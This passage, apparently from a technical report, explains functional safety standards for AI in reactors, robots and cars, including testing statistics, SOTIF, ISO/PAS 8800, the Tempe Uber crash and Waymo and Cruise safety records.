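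Class III is for AI that nobody knows how to make safe enough. ISO/IEC give no worked example, but a large language model that reads operators' messages and decides whether to shut down a reactor would probably qualify. Operators could type anything, and no accepted method could show that the model would decide correctly every time. ISO/IEC accept Class III technology only at level D, where isolation keeps it from affecting the safety function.

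The choice between Class II and Class III depends heavily on judgement. For the robot, ISO/IEC ask what counts as a correct output and when developers may stop testing. They list suitable evidence, such as accuracy per pixel and per image, independent review, and stopping rules that the developers fix in advance. Because such methods exist, ISO/IEC put the network in Class II, but they do not state how accurate it must be or which SIL it could reach. A Class II rating therefore means that developers have a plausible plan for gathering evidence, and an optimistic developer could claim the rating too easily.

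TR 5469 only provides information, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing TS 22440. Part 1 contains the requirements, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German record of the project, states that engineers should use them together with existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 gives examples.

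When ISO and IEC approved the project in 2023, they planned to publish in 2026. The comment round on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. A committee draft still needs further approval before publication. Car makers have a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800. Myklebust and colleagues expect certification bodies to ask for compliance with technical reports and specifications, even though neither is a full standard.

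### How much testing would be enough

Developers could in principle ignore how a network works and simply test it for long enough. Suppose that dangerous failures occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in t hours is then e^(−λt). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/t ≈ 3/t.

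After t hours without a dangerous failure, engineers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/t. For a function that acts only on demand, the same reasoning gives a failure probability below about 3/n after n successful demands. These are the amounts of failure-free testing needed to reach the least strict end of each SIL band:

| SIL | Low demand: successful demands | Continuous: failure-free operation |
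|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 34 years |
| 2 | 300 | 340 years |
| 3 | 3,000 | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 30,000 | 34,000 years |

The last figure corresponds to a rate of 10⁻⁸ an hour, which takes about 3 × 10⁸ hours to demonstrate. A fleet of 10,000 robots would need 3.4 years. One dangerous failure in that time would raise the 3 in the formula to 4.7. If the developers then retrained the network, the count would strictly have to start again from zero, because they would have a different network.

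The IET considers it unlikely that testing alone can demonstrate the integrity that functional safety standards require. The table supports this view for continuous operation. A function that rarely acts would need only 3,000 test demands for SIL 3, but each must be an independent sample of the demands the function will meet in service. Three thousand video frames of the same worker crossing the same aisle amount to little more than one test. Somebody must also know the right answer for each test. If the robot fails to detect a worker but happens to pass at a safe distance, the test log may not record a failure.

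The formula also assumes that test conditions match those in service. A warehouse may install new lamps, replace its cameras or start using reflective packaging, and the old record is then weak evidence of safety under the new conditions. But knowing the conditions can shorten the testing. ISO/IEC suggest including more of the rare events that have severe consequences in the tests. If the robot could hurt someone only while a person was nearby, and someone was nearby for one hour in every thousand, testing only those hours would reduce the 34,000 years to 34. That reduction is valid only if the engineers are right about when harm can occur.

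Evidence from before the tests can help too, but how much depends on what could be wrong. Suppose that analysis of the design and data has made engineers 90 percent sure that a network's failure rate is below 10⁻⁸ an hour, and that the rate is 10⁻⁵ if they are mistaken. A bad network would get through 300,000 hours without failing only about 5 percent of the time. After such a test, Bayes' rule raises their confidence to

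0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 99.4 percent.

But if a bad network would fail at a rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour, it would pass the same test 97 percent of the time, and their confidence would stay at about 90 percent. Thirty-four years of testing can expose a very bad network but can hardly distinguish a fairly good one from an excellent one, so they need good grounds for the original 90 percent.

Field experience is another source of evidence. Lundteigen cites a suggestion by the certification company Exida that a device needs 30 million hours of use, in at least ten applications, before engineers rely on its field record. A thousand devices would take 3.4 years to collect that much. If none of them failed dangerously, the 95 percent upper bound on the dangerous failure rate would be 10⁻⁷ an hour, the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Lundteigen warns that a software or hardware upgrade can invalidate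 such a record, and developers tend to update learned components often.

### Putting a conventional monitor around the network

Engineers can avoid most of this burden by letting a simpler device limit or override the learned component. ISO/IEC describe two main arrangements. In one, a monitor checks for dangerous behaviour and, if it finds any, switches to a backup, which may be a conventional controller or just a power cut. In the other, a limiter, or "safety cage", restricts the commands the learned component can give. The IET expects many systems to need a rule-based layer like this.

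The owner of the pressure vessel in the previous section tolerates a rupture no more than once in 20,000 years. If a neural network controls the outlet valve and the vessel has no other protection, the network's errors must not cause ruptures more often than that, assuming the valve itself never sticks. By the 3/t rule, showing this would take 60,000 years of failure-free testing.

With the conventional safety function, which closes the inlet valve at 12 bar and fails in no more than one of 2,000 demands, the network may drive the pressure to 12 bar once in ten years. Showing that it stays within this limit takes 30 years without such an event, or three years on ten identical vessels. The safety function reduces the testing by a factor of 2,000 because engineers can show its reliability by established methods. If the network turns out to cause a demand every year, the safety function has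 to be ten times more reliable, which moves it from SIL 3 to SIL 4.

The monitor must also act early enough. Suppose the vessel can withstand 15 bar, the monitor starts closing the inlet valve at 12 bar, and the valve takes two seconds to close. If the network's worst command raises the pressure by 1 bar a second, the pressure peaks at no more than 14 bar. If the owner later installs a stronger pump that can raise the pressure by 2 bar a second, it could reach 16 bar even if the monitor works perfectly. This is why ISO/IEC warn that fixed limits on a controller's output are usually unsuitable for machines that respond with a delay. The limits must account for the machine's current state and where it could go next.

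A monitor can fail to protect against a faulty sensor if it shares that sensor with the network. If both read the same pressure gauge and it sticks at a low value, the network may keep raising the pressure while the monitor detects nothing wrong. A gauge that sticks this way once in 100 years could cause ruptures at 200 times the tolerable rate. Giving the monitor a separate gauge, preferably of a different type, removes most of this risk.

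Some monitors reduce performance too much. ISO/IEC observe that if the limits are too tight, the learned component ends up behaving like the limiter, so using a learned component brings no benefit. The method also needs a safe state to switch to. A plant can usually shut down, but a car that stops in the fast lane may cause an accident.

A person can act as the backup. Myklebust and colleagues propose a human supervisor who receives reports from a separate monitoring program and controls any retraining. People are better at these slower decisions than at taking over within seconds. ISO/IEC give the example of a driver who does not notice black ice, cannot understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes control.

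The hardest limit is what the monitor can detect. Pressure is easy to measure, but no simple instrument measures whether a person is in the way. A laser scanner near the floor could stop the warehouse robot when it detects a standing worker's legs, but it would miss a worker on a low platform whose arm hangs into the robot's path. If the owner installed cameras and a neural network to detect such people, the scanner could not back up the network in those cases, so the network would need the full evidence that the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary.

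A second network could check the first, but common causes of failure would weaken the pair, as they did the two shutdown valves. ISO/IEC recommend developing the networks with separate teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors. Different sensors probably matter most for the robot, because two cameras in the same dark aisle can both miss the same worker, even if their networks had very different training.

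## Harm without malfunction, and ISO/PAS 8800

A camera system can miss a worker in a dark aisle even when its lens, chip and network are all working as designed. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, deals with malfunctions, where some part of the car does not behave as specified. It is based on the assumption that the specified behaviour is safe. This is reasonable for an electronic steering lock, because engineers can fully specify when the lock may engage.

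The assumption became a poor one when car makers began selling functions that brake or steer in response to what a camera or radar detects. Low sun behind a pedestrian can wash out the camera image, so an emergency braking system does nothing. No component has failed, so an analyst who lists component failures will not find the cause. Developing the system to ASIL D instead of ASIL B would give the car more dependable electronics and more carefully checked software, but the sun would still dazzle the camera.

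### Safety of the intended functionality

Car makers therefore wrote a second standard, ISO 21448, which ISO published in 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by shortcomings in the function itself or in how engineers implemented it. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) explains that SOTIF matters where safety depends on a system's awareness of its surroundings. Examples are emergency braking and every level of driving automation, from help with steering or speed (level 1) to a car that needs no driver anywhere (level 5).

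A shortcoming of this kind is called a "functional insufficiency", and it can take two forms. An insufficiency of specification means the designers left something out, such as what the car should do about a person lying in the road. A performance insufficiency means the technology cannot do what the designers wanted, as with the dazzled camera. Either can stay harmless for years until a "triggering condition", a specific circumstance such as low sun, sets off the dangerous behaviour.

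Systematic failures can be hard to distinguish from SOTIF problems. If a programmer enters a pressure limit in the wrong unit, the software departs from its specification, so ISO 26262 applies. But if a designer chooses a limit that is too high for some weather, the specification itself is inadequate, and the problem falls under SOTIF. One team may classify a missed pedestrian under ISO 26262 and another under SOTIF, depending on how demanding their specifications are. The two standards are meant to be used together, so it matters more that someone looks for the problem than which standard they file it under.

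ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, an idea from Guide 51. If a car steers itself well for hours but needs a driver to watch the road, its designers should expect some drivers to stop watching.

### Known and unknown scenarios

SOTIF engineers sort the scenarios a car may meet into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developers | Area 1 | Area 2 |
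| Unknown to the developers | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers aim to make areas 2 and 3 small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. For area 2, they test the car in each known hazardous scenario and change the design until the car handles it safely. They may add a sensor, lower the speed, or narrow the operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. Scenarios that the car now handles safely move to area 1, and those it can no longer enter no longer belong to any area.

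Area 3 is harder because developers can't write a test for a scenario they haven't thought of. They search for such scenarios with long road tests, randomly varied simulations and reports from cars already on sale. Once they find one, it moves into area 2, where they can work on it.

How well road testing shrinks area 3 depends on how the unknown hazards are distributed. Consider two cars, each of which meets a dangerous condition unknown to its developers once in 10,000 km. For one car there are ten such conditions, each occurring once in 100,000 km, and a million kilometres of testing will almost certainly reveal them all. For the other there are 1,000 conditions, each occurring once in 10 million km. The same amount of testing reveals any one of them with a probability of

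1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5 percent,

so the developers find about 95. Even if they correct all 95 perfectly, the car will still meet an unknown dangerous condition about once in 11,000 km.

Developers can tell which situation they are in by how often problems repeat. The first test team keeps seeing the same ten problems, while the second sees a new one almost every time. A team that is still finding new problems at a steady rate has little reason to think that area 3 is small, however many it has already fixed.

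### The crash in Tempe

The standard example of harm without malfunction predates ISO 21448. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat. In its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the road was dry and had street lighting, and that the self-driving system was working normally, with no fault messages.

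The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive's report on the investigators' findings. At 40 miles an hour that is about 100 metres away, and a car braking hard on a dry road can stop from that speed in about 23 metres. But the software changed its label for her several times, classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown "other" object.

These changes mattered because the software's predictions of movement depended on the label. It predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane and treated an "other" object as stationary. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that each new label also reset the tracking, so the software lost the history that would have shown her walking steadily into the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to steer around her as if she were stationary. Moments later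 it identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan.

By then 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after the pause, the car would only slow gradually and sound an alert. The alert came about 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. According to Streetsblog USA, the company told investigators it did this because the braking was not compatible with the self-driving system.

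A rough calculation shows what the pause may have cost. At 40 miles an hour, or 17.9 metres a second, the car was about 21.5 metres from Herzberg when 1.2 seconds remained. If the brakes had immediately slowed it by 7 metres a second every second, its speed on reaching her would have been

√(17.9² − 2 × 7 × 21.5) ≈ 4.4 metres a second,

or about 10 miles an hour. She would also have had another 0.7 seconds to get out of the way. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so this is somewhat optimistic, but the difference from a collision at nearly 40 miles an hour is large.

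In SOTIF terms, the unstable labels were a performance insufficiency, and the triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The designers also left a gap in the specification. KPBS (2019) reported that investigators found the system did not recognise Herzberg as a jaywalking pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people who cross outside a crosswalk. The pause and the disabled brakes were deliberate choices that removed the last protection against both problems.

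Uber should have known about this scenario, even though its software did not account for it. Pedestrians had crossed at that spot before, and the nearest crosswalk was 360 feet away. A few hours working through a list of the ways people cross roads would probably have revealed it. The Tempe crash is therefore strong evidence that someone has to look for unknown hazards, and only weak evidence that they are impossible to find.

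Several failings were outside the software. The operator was watching a video on a mobile device, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Less than five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one, as Fortune (2019) reported, while its rival Cruise used two. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

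An operator's attention drifting during a quiet drive is foreseeable misuse, and Uber's design relied on its operator's attention more than on any other protection. A second operator, or a camera that checked where she was looking, would have made that reliance less risky. The NTSB also recommended that the US road safety regulator require companies to submit safety self-assessments for such tests, as the regulator noted in its reply (NHTSA, 2020).

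Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is plausible, since engineers can replay a known scenario until the software passes. The improvement shows that they had dealt with this one scenario, but not how many others remained in area 3.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 was written with trained networks in mind. In a 2025 briefing, *「ISO/PAS 8800 道路車輛－安全與人工智慧」簡介*, the Taiwanese legal researcher Chen Chia-pei argues that ISO 26262 doesn't adequately address the uncertainty of AI, and that ISO 21448 lacks complete measures for AI failures. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is meant to fill this gap. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full standard because it needs less agreement.

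ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers errors caused by hardware faults, development mistakes and insufficient outputs, such as a missed pedestrian. Engineers adapt ISO 26262 for the first two kinds and extend ISO 21448 for the third. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some AI that ISO 21448 does not, such as a program that tunes an engine. It leaves the hazard analysis of the whole car to the older standards, so a team using it starts from safety requirements that others have already assigned to the AI.

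The table follows the document's main clauses. The examples are illustrations.

| Clause | Subject | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | How AI errors arise and cause harm | Too few training images of people pushing bicycles lead to unstable labels and late braking |
| 7 | Safety management and lifecycle | After each retraining, the team repeats the affected tests |
| 8 | Assurance argument | The team sets out why its evidence supports release |
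| 9 | Safety requirements | The team states how far away the network must detect a person |
| 10 | Technology and architecture | The team adds a lidar, which measures distance with laser light |
| 11 | Data | The team decides how many night scenes to collect |
| 12 | Verification and validation | Engineers test with dummies on a track as well as in simulation |
| 13 | Safety analysis | Analysts look for a common cause behind the missed pedestrians |
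| 14 | Operation | Cars on the road report near misses, and the team retrains the network |
| 15 | Development tools | Engineers check that the training software calculates correctly |

The lifecycle is a loop. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025), a safety researcher at the University of York, applies part of it to a network that detects stop signs. He starts with the "input space", everything the network may have to process. This includes semantic properties, such as road type and weather, and syntactic properties, such as image size and resolution. Engineers refine both as they learn which features of the surroundings affect the network's output.

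If the network meets its requirements in only part of the input space, its developers must also report this to the team responsible for the whole car. That team might then add a radar or keep the car off the road in heavy rain. At Uber, the developers could have reported that the software had no way to predict the path of a person crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

### From a missed pedestrian to a data set

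Hawkins shows how a requirement for a car becomes a requirement for a network. The vehicle-level analysis sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers divide this by the number of signs the car will pass, and work out how many camera frames must show each sign for the car to respond in time. The network must therefore correctly detect a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the car's planned path. It must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

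The same steps apply to pedestrians. The car in this example drives in a town at up to 50 km/h, and all the figures are invented.

| Level | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Overlooks a pedestrian in its path at most once in 10 million km | Set by the vehicle-level analysis |
| One encounter | At most 1 miss in 1,000,000 | The car has one such encounter every 10 km |
| Camera and network | At most 1 miss in 10,000 | A lidar detects 99 of every 100 pedestrians that the camera misses |
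| Network output | Detects the person in at least 7 of 14 frames in 9,999 of 10,000 encounters | The car must react before it is 30 m away |
| Test data | 30,000 independent encounters with no miss | The 3/n rule, for 95 percent confidence |

The 30 metres come from the car's stopping distance. At 50 km/h it travels 13.9 metres a second. If the computer needs half a second to react and the brakes slow the car by 5 metres a second every second, it needs

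13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 5) ≈ 26 metres,

and the remaining 4 metres are a margin. If the camera can first make out a person at 50 metres, the car covers the 20 metres in between in 1.44 seconds. A camera that takes ten frames a second supplies 14 frames in that time, and the software that controls the brakes waits until the network has detected a person in seven of them. A child who runs out ten metres ahead needs a different requirement, probably a lower speed near parked cars.

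The table counts encounters, rather than frames as for the stop signs, because errors in different frames are not independent. A network that misses a woman in a dark coat in one frame is likely to miss her in the next. If errors were independent, a network that detected pedestrians in 95 percent of all frames would fall short of seven detections in fewer than one in ten million encounters. In the worst case, however, a network with the same average detects 95 percent of pedestrians in every frame and the other 5 percent in none, so the camera channel misses one person in 20.

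False alarms also need a limit. Hawkins sets the chance of a false stop sign at roughly 1 percent per frame. At ten frames a second, that would allow one false detection every ten seconds on average. This is tolerable only if the rest of the system ignores isolated detections. Requiring a detection to appear in more frames before braking reduces false alarms but delays the response to real people. Uber's one-second pause was a crude version of this tradeoff.

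The data set then has to contain enough of the rare encounters. If people pushing bicycles at night make up one in every 1,000 encounters, a random sample of 30,000 will include only about 30. If the network detects all 30 people, the team can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it misses fewer than one in ten such people. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 independent encounters. Collecting them through ordinary driving would take 30 million km, so the team would have to stage many of them on a test track or generate them by computer, and then show that these substitutes resemble real encounters.

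The labels used to test a network must be more accurate than the network. If labelers miss one pedestrian in every 1,000, a network that misses the same ones will appear perfect, and the test cannot support a claim of one miss in 10,000. Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 therefore sets out a separate lifecycle for data, from safety analysis and requirements through design and checking to maintenance.

After release, the manufacturer can check the assumptions behind the numbers. If the cars meet a pedestrian every 2 km instead of every 10 km, the permissible share of misses falls to one in five million encounters, even though the network has not changed. Under clause 14, the team would evaluate the risk in the field and take countermeasures. If it retrained the network, it would validate and approve the network again. The team would also update its assurance argument, the evidence-based case that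 the AI is safe enough for this car.

### Guidance without thresholds

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no universal pass mark. ISO says the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project therefore has to build its own argument that its risk is low enough. The document concentrates on machine learning and covers its general principles, not the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

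This restraint is sensible for the network itself. A requirement to detect pedestrians at 30 metres suits a car that drives at 50 km/h but would be dangerous on a motorway. A detection rate of 95 percent means little without the rule that turns detections into braking. The reasoning is much weaker for the car as a whole, because pedestrians have the same interest in not being hit whichever technology the manufacturer chose. Two manufacturers could both follow the document carefully and release cars that miss pedestrians at very different rates.

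Certification does not close this gap. The Chinese car maker Geely received the first certificate for AI safety processes under ISO/PAS 8800, according to the trade publication S&P Global AutoTechInsight. Like a certificate that developers followed the SIL 3 methods, it is evidence about how the company works and does not measure how often its cars cause harm.

ISO's guidance on automated driving, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), has an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to cars that drive themselves under stated conditions. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. According to the records of DIN, the German standards body, work began in June on two technical reports, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

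In October ISO registered the first parts of a full international standard. Part 1 of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* will define the terms, and Part 2 will contain general requirements for any type of AI. Later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning.

### One failure in 10,000 hours

A month earlier, Chinese state media had announced an international standard for AI safety in cars, with one project leader from China and one from the United States. Experts from Germany, France, Japan and other countries are also taking part. The report, *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (Wang, 2026), describes it as the first such standard in which China has taken a leading role. The standard may become part of the new ISO 8800 series, but the announcement gives no ISO number to confirm this.

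Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, told the broadcaster CRI that the main aim was to set quantitative indicators for AI safety. His example for autonomous driving was at most one failure in 10,000 operating hours. Engineers would then divide this allowance among the car's AI subsystems in different scenarios. Li presented the figure as a well-known measure, so it may not be a limit in the published standard.

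One failure in 10,000 hours is a rate of 10⁻⁴ an hour. Driving is continuous operation, for which SIL 1 allows 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. If every failure were dangerous, Li's figure would be ten times the highest rate SIL 1 allows and 10,000 times the hardware target for ASIL D. For functions that rarely act, 10⁻⁴ is also the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, but there it is a probability of failure per demand rather than an hourly rate.

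At this rate, a thousand robotaxis that each drive ten hours a day would together have one failure a day. How serious that is depends on what counts as a failure. If it is any event in which the AI cannot continue driving and a backup stops the car safely, a passenger may lose only a few minutes. If one failure in 1,000 is dangerous, the rate of dangerous failures is 10⁻⁷ an hour, on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The overall failure rate can also be tested before release, since 100 cars could demonstrate it with 95 percent confidence by each driving 300 hours without a failure.

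The standard will therefore have to define "failure" for the number to be meaningful, because a count based on fault messages would have recorded no failure in Tempe. Li says the standard will address inadequate AI performance as well as system failures, which suggests a broad definition.

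## How safe is safe enough: the evidence from driverless cars

A failure rate can't show whether a car is safe until someone sets a limit to compare it with, and ISO/PAS 8800 leaves each project to set that limit. Regulators and companies mostly rely on three tests of acceptable risk, and a car can pass one but fail another.

### Three tests of acceptable risk

The car standards require the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 defines this by what society accepts in the context, and Guide 51 defines tolerable risk similarly, so the test has no numerical threshold. Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs driverless robotaxis for passengers in several US cities, uses this test before it releases new software. Its engineers break down the possible hazards, set criteria for them and check the evidence against those criteria.

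British law instead requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive wrote for its own staff, takes the definition from a 1949 judgment against the National Coal Board. An owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a safety measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A company may therefore have to adopt a measure that costs more than its benefits are worth, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not require.

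Inspectors usually decide by comparing a site with recognised good practice. For harder cases, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of major hazard sites, gives rough figures. Inspectors divide the cost of a measure by the number of deaths it would prevent, and compare the result with about £1 million, the value placed on preventing one death. If the cost per death prevented is no more than twice that value, the company must adopt the measure. The higher the risk, the higher this cost must be before the company can refuse, rising to at least ten times the value where the risk is almost unacceptable.

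The third test, often called positive risk balance, is whether the car does less harm overall than human drivers would over the same distance. Suppose two robotaxi fleets each drive 500 million miles a year, on roads where human drivers would kill five people over that distance.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | 2 | 7 |
| Cheapest further safety measure | £1.5 million per death prevented | £30 million per death prevented |
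| Better than human drivers? | Yes | No |
| Risk as low as reasonably practicable? | No | Yes, unless the risk is too high to tolerate at any cost |

Fleet A kills fewer than half as many people as human drivers would, but its owner has refused to fit a sensor that would save one life a year for £1.5 million. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support the refusal because the sensor costs 1.5 times the value of its benefit, but ALARP would still require the sensor because that cost is far from grossly disproportionate. Fleet B's owner has taken every proportionate safety measure, and its cars still kill more people than human drivers would. Whether either fleet's risk is unreasonable depends on facts that aren't in the table, such as who dies and whether the owner knew about the defect.

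### Proving it by driving

The comparison with human drivers is the easiest test to explain, but it needs a great deal of driving. In 2016 Google's 55 test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had covered about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such a fleet would have to go. US crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/t rule from the section on machine learning, a fleet would need

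3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. If the cars were really 20 percent safer than people, demonstrating the difference would probably take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove a car safe before its release. Waymo has since driven almost exactly the distance they calculated, reaching 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This does not refute their conclusion, because Waymo collected most of the evidence by running a public taxi service, which cities had to accept before the proof was available.

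Safety engineers still argue about the estimate. Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini's defence of it in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list exchange. Strigini considers the conclusion right if accident-free driving is the only evidence, but notes that the method assumes that neither the car nor its use changes. Waymo's figures combine many versions of its software and hardware. Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool data this way, for example when studying automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers together. Pooling is a fair way to measure the service's record so far, but it gives weaker grounds for trusting the next version, for which Waymo relies on its checks before release.

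### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over all the miles its cars drove, that is about 180 crashes, regardless of who was at fault, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95 percent less frequent, with about three where human drivers would have had 58.

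The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo takes their crashes from police records and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the about 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would be 74 percent, so the correction explains only a small part of the difference. Waymo does not adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

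The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, alcohol was a factor in 41 percent of fatal US crashes, so a car that only matched the average could be a good deal worse than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo's margin over the average is large enough to make this less worrying, but nobody can calculate sober drivers' crash rate directly, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The age of the human-driven cars seems to matter little. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 percent fewer than recent human-driven models.

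The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and finds 81 percent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own result. The reduction was 68 percent for all crashes serious enough that people would normally report them to the police. It ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco, but in Austin the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. The institute could study only Waymo because other robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage.

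The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Those 88 crashes make up about half of its total. Many may be the fault of the driver behind, but a robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly could also contribute.

Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. Even with no deaths in 271 million miles, the upper limit on its death rate would be 3 ÷ 271 million, or about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is about the same as the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. One fatal crash, whoever caused it, would raise the limit to about 1.7. If Waymo's true rate were 80 percent below the national rate, it would need to drive about 580 million miles with no more than two deaths to show that its rate was lower by any amount. The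 national rate is also a poor benchmark, because it includes freeways and country roads.

There is indirect evidence that driverless cars reduce deaths. Deaths and serious injuries often come from the same sorts of crash, so a 95 percent fall in serious crashes makes a fall in deaths likely. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Neither kind of evidence would reveal a rare fault that nearly always kills someone.

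### What the average leaves out

All these figures are for surface streets, since Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) similarly caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. An 82 percent reduction on those roads is little evidence of how the cars behave on a freeway at 65 miles an hour.

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also describes a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV called the incursions into work zones "an imminent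 hazard to public safety".

Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was its second freeway halt of the year, after similar incidents in May led to a restriction and corrective steps. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) adds that Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June. The problem still came back, which can happen when unknown scenarios remain in area 3 of the SOTIF scheme.

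*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo, nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. Crash statistics therefore could not have given a warning, since a drive through a closed lane with no workers in it counts as just another mile without a crash. Unlike one person's mistake at roadworks, the fault is systematic, so the whole fleet shares it.

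The crash that ended the robotaxi business of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary and rival of Waymo, involved a different kind of gap. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash. It dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

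Perhaps no driver could have avoided the first impact. The dragging resulted from a separate decision to pull over, whereas an attentive person would almost certainly have kept the car still after hitting somebody. Cruise's engineers had treated pulling over as the safe state, which it usually is. In a table of crash rates, the whole event counts as one injury crash started by another driver. Cruise's early accounts to the authorities left out the dragging or failed to make it clear, and the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

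### Koopman's objection and the cost of delay

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that cases like these count against a robotaxi however good its average is. He makes this argument in his book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and in later work with the law professor William Widen. The law does not judge human drivers by their average. Someone who has driven for 30 years without an accident and then runs a red light into a cyclist is still negligent, and the cyclist can still sue. Koopman and Widen would apply the same duty of care to a computer driver and hold its manufacturer responsible for any breach. On this view, trying to get past a police roadblock is negligent even if nobody is hurt, regardless of the 82 percent figure.

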